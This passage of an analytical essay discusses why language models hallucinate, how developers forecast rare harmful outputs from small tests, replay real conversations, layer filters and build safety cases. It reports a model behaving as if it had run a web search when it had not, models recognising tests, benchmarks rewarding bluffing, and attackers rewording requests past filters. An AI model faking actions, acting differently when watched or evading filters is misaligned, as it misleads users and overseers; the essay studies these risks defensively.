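*Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of the theorem: a calibrated model must produce some false statements, and their rate is about equal to the missing mass. Both require the error terms to be small. If some unseen facts may be much more common than others, the third term also grows with the size of the training set. The bound is then uninformative unless false statements outnumber true ones by a factor much larger than the number of training examples.

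The third premise of the open-world argument is hard to dispute for arbitrary facts. A pedestrian detector can interpolate between the coat colours in its training data, but a language model cannot infer Adam Kalai's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it is trained on.

### Twenty per cent of birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a base model, one that has had only pretraining, to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Let *N* be the number of training examples, *s* the share of them whose question appears only once with an actual answer, *E* the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ the miscalibration. With at least 99% probability,

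error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Suppose the data contain 100 million statements of birthdays. Twenty million people are mentioned once each, and the other 80 million statements are about famous people, so *s* is 0.2. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes the second term 0.005, and the third is 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model therefore gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does nearly this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% here. The older bound gives no useful minimum for birthdays, because it subtracts 300/364, or about 0.82, which is more than *s*.

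The number of people with one mention, 20 million, indicates how often a question will concern somebody who isn't in the data at all. The model can still get the birthdays of those 20 million right, because it can memorise a date from a single example. The result assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. The error rate will be much lower if users ask mainly about Einstein, and higher if they ask about their neighbours.

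Collecting more text may help only slowly, because the missing mass of a heavy-tailed distribution can take enormous amounts of data to shrink.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of fixed questions and a calculator that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, which is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

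Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining hallucinations partly on how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model that is 90% sure would break even by answering, and a less confident one should decline.

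A model that declined to answer whenever it lacked the answer wouldn't need complete data. A car that stops when it doesn't recognise something follows the same policy, but stopping on a freeway is much riskier than declining to answer a question. Like the car, the model has to detect when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activations helped predict whether their answers were correct. In practice, hallucinations are among the failures that have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

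### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The theorem doesn't cover harmful behaviour such as helping a poisoner, so developers have to estimate how often it occurs from tests. A test may have a thousand prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn from tests that produce no failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each prompt has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour. That probability may be one in 10,000 for one prompt and one in a million for another, even if both produce a refusal when a tester tries them once.

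They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow predictably with the number of prompts. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* prompts, −log *p* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. Their method plots the ten riskiest test prompts on a scale where this relationship is a straight line, fits a line to them, and extends it.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest 1% each succeed with a probability of at least one in 10⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% with a probability of at least one in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts would succeed about once in 460 tries (an exponent of 2.7), and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60 (an exponent of 1.8).

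To check their forecasts, Jones and his co-authors had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make each forecast, then compared it with the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that.

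Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating over six, and they had no way to check a forecast over that range. They also assumed that the test prompts came from the same distribution as later prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### Rare kinds of prompt

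A forecast can fail even if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 belongs to a kind that the model handles very badly. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, but ten million prompts in deployment will include about 100. If the test misses that kind, the line describes only the other kinds, just as counts from the staged photographs gave no information about umbrellas.

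Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that if a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can succeed.

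They therefore propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only reduced the risk. This is a promising way to make a heavy tail more predictable, but the deployment set is also finite, and the training gives no assurance about any kind of prompt missing from it.

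Other researchers try to measure small probabilities directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that models which normally refuse harmful requests may still comply occasionally when someone repeats the request many times. Harmless-looking changes of wording can also alter the probability of compliance by orders of magnitude. They use importance sampling, drawing responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and devote more of their samples to partly written responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Both methods reduce the work needed to find out how a model responds to a given prompt, but developers still have to decide which prompts to try.

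### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested new models on its customers' conversations instead of inventing prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recorded conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

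The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for the newest model, GPT-5.4, was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real product. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was usually more accurate where rates had changed by at least half.

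Williams and colleagues note that if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten such failures daily. Old conversations also don't include the uses people will find for a new model's abilities, much as recordings of human drivers contain few emergencies at speeds people avoid.

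### Restricting what a model can do

Designers can restrict what a text system does more tightly than a fence can restrict what happens in a mine. If a bank's assistant can only choose from 200 approved responses, no customer message can make it write anything else. It may choose the wrong response, but the bank's staff can read all 200 in advance. The restricted-domain reply is therefore stronger for narrow text products than for cars, but weaker for general assistants, which would lose most of their usefulness under such a limit.

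Developers of general assistants use filters instead, often a second learned model that looks for forbidden content in prompts or answers. The filter has to recognise forbidden content to block it, just as a self-driving car has to recognise work zones to avoid them. But users can deliberately disguise a request by rewording it, translating it or spreading it over several messages. OpenAI's answer is a "layered safety stack", as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025). The layers' misses won't be independent, because attackers look for wordings that get past all of them. If the misses were independent, three layers that each missed one attack in 100 would together miss one in a million.

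Developers can restrict an agent's permissions, for instance by cutting off its internet access, but this works only if the restrictions have no gaps. In 2026, agents under test reached real systems in ways their developers had not foreseen. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one such case, involving an unreleased OpenAI model.

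### Capability thresholds and safety cases

The leading developers already judge their models largely by consequences. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the companies' policies as protocols for keeping risks at an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* focuses on catastrophic and "systemic" risks rather than errors such as a wrong birthday. Such policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

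Gaps in the data can be irrelevant when a model is below a capability threshold. If a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, no prompt will get that help from it, including prompts nobody has thought of. But testers check this by trying to get the model's best performance, and they may not find the prompt or tools that would produce it. Once a model is above the threshold, safety depends on its refusals and filters, and rare prompts matter again.

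In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) join a recent debate about whether safety cases can work for the most advanced AI models. A safety case needs a specified context, which a general-purpose model lacks, so a developer would do better to write one for a particular service, including its users, filters and monitoring. Forecasts like those of Williams and colleagues could serve as evidence in that safety case, because anyone with access to the later conversations can check them.

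There is less agreement on how much such evidence proves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the evidence with help from more than 100 experts. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the report warns of an "evaluation gap": benchmark results alone do not reliably predict risk in real use. It adds that this and other gaps "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim".

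Judging by consequences is harder for language models than for cars in two ways. A car does most of its harm by hitting things, and a sensor can measure the distance to them. The harm from a text depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the same paragraph about a toxin may help a doctor or a poisoner. The worst outcomes are also much worse than a car crash, so a developer must show that they are far less likely. But most bad answers do no immediate harm. A reader can check a doubtful claim before acting on it, while a car must react within seconds.

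### The comparison with licensed professionals

Doctors and lawyers, like drivers, get their licences without having seen every kind of case, so it would be unreasonable to require that only of a language model. The more ambitious claim, that a model is fit to practise if it passes a professional exam, is weaker than the equivalent claim about self-driving cars and driving tests, because a driving test consists of driving, while a written exam covers only part of a doctor's work. Each exam also covers only one profession, but the same model answers questions about all of them.

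Exams, like most benchmarks, reward bluffing, so they may even teach the wrong habit. Kalai and colleagues observe that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school.

Models can also recognise tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own recorded work, it identified at least 98.9% of the material from each type of conventional test as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The replayed conversations were much harder to tell from real ones. Learner drivers also know they are being tested and probably drive more carefully than usual, but there are decades of data on licensed drivers and no comparable record for a model released last month.

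One arrangement avoids licensing the model by keeping a licensed person responsible for its work. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. The risk of such a fine gives professionals a reason to check what a model writes, but it protects clients only if the professionals do check. Robotaxi passengers don't have this protection because no licensed professional is in the car to check the system's driving.

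Developers can test a model on 100,000 real conversations before releasing it and again after every update, which an employer cannot do with a human candidate. If none of the replies shows a given kind of misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 33,000 on how often it occurs. At a billion replies a day, that bound still allows up to 30,000 cases a day.
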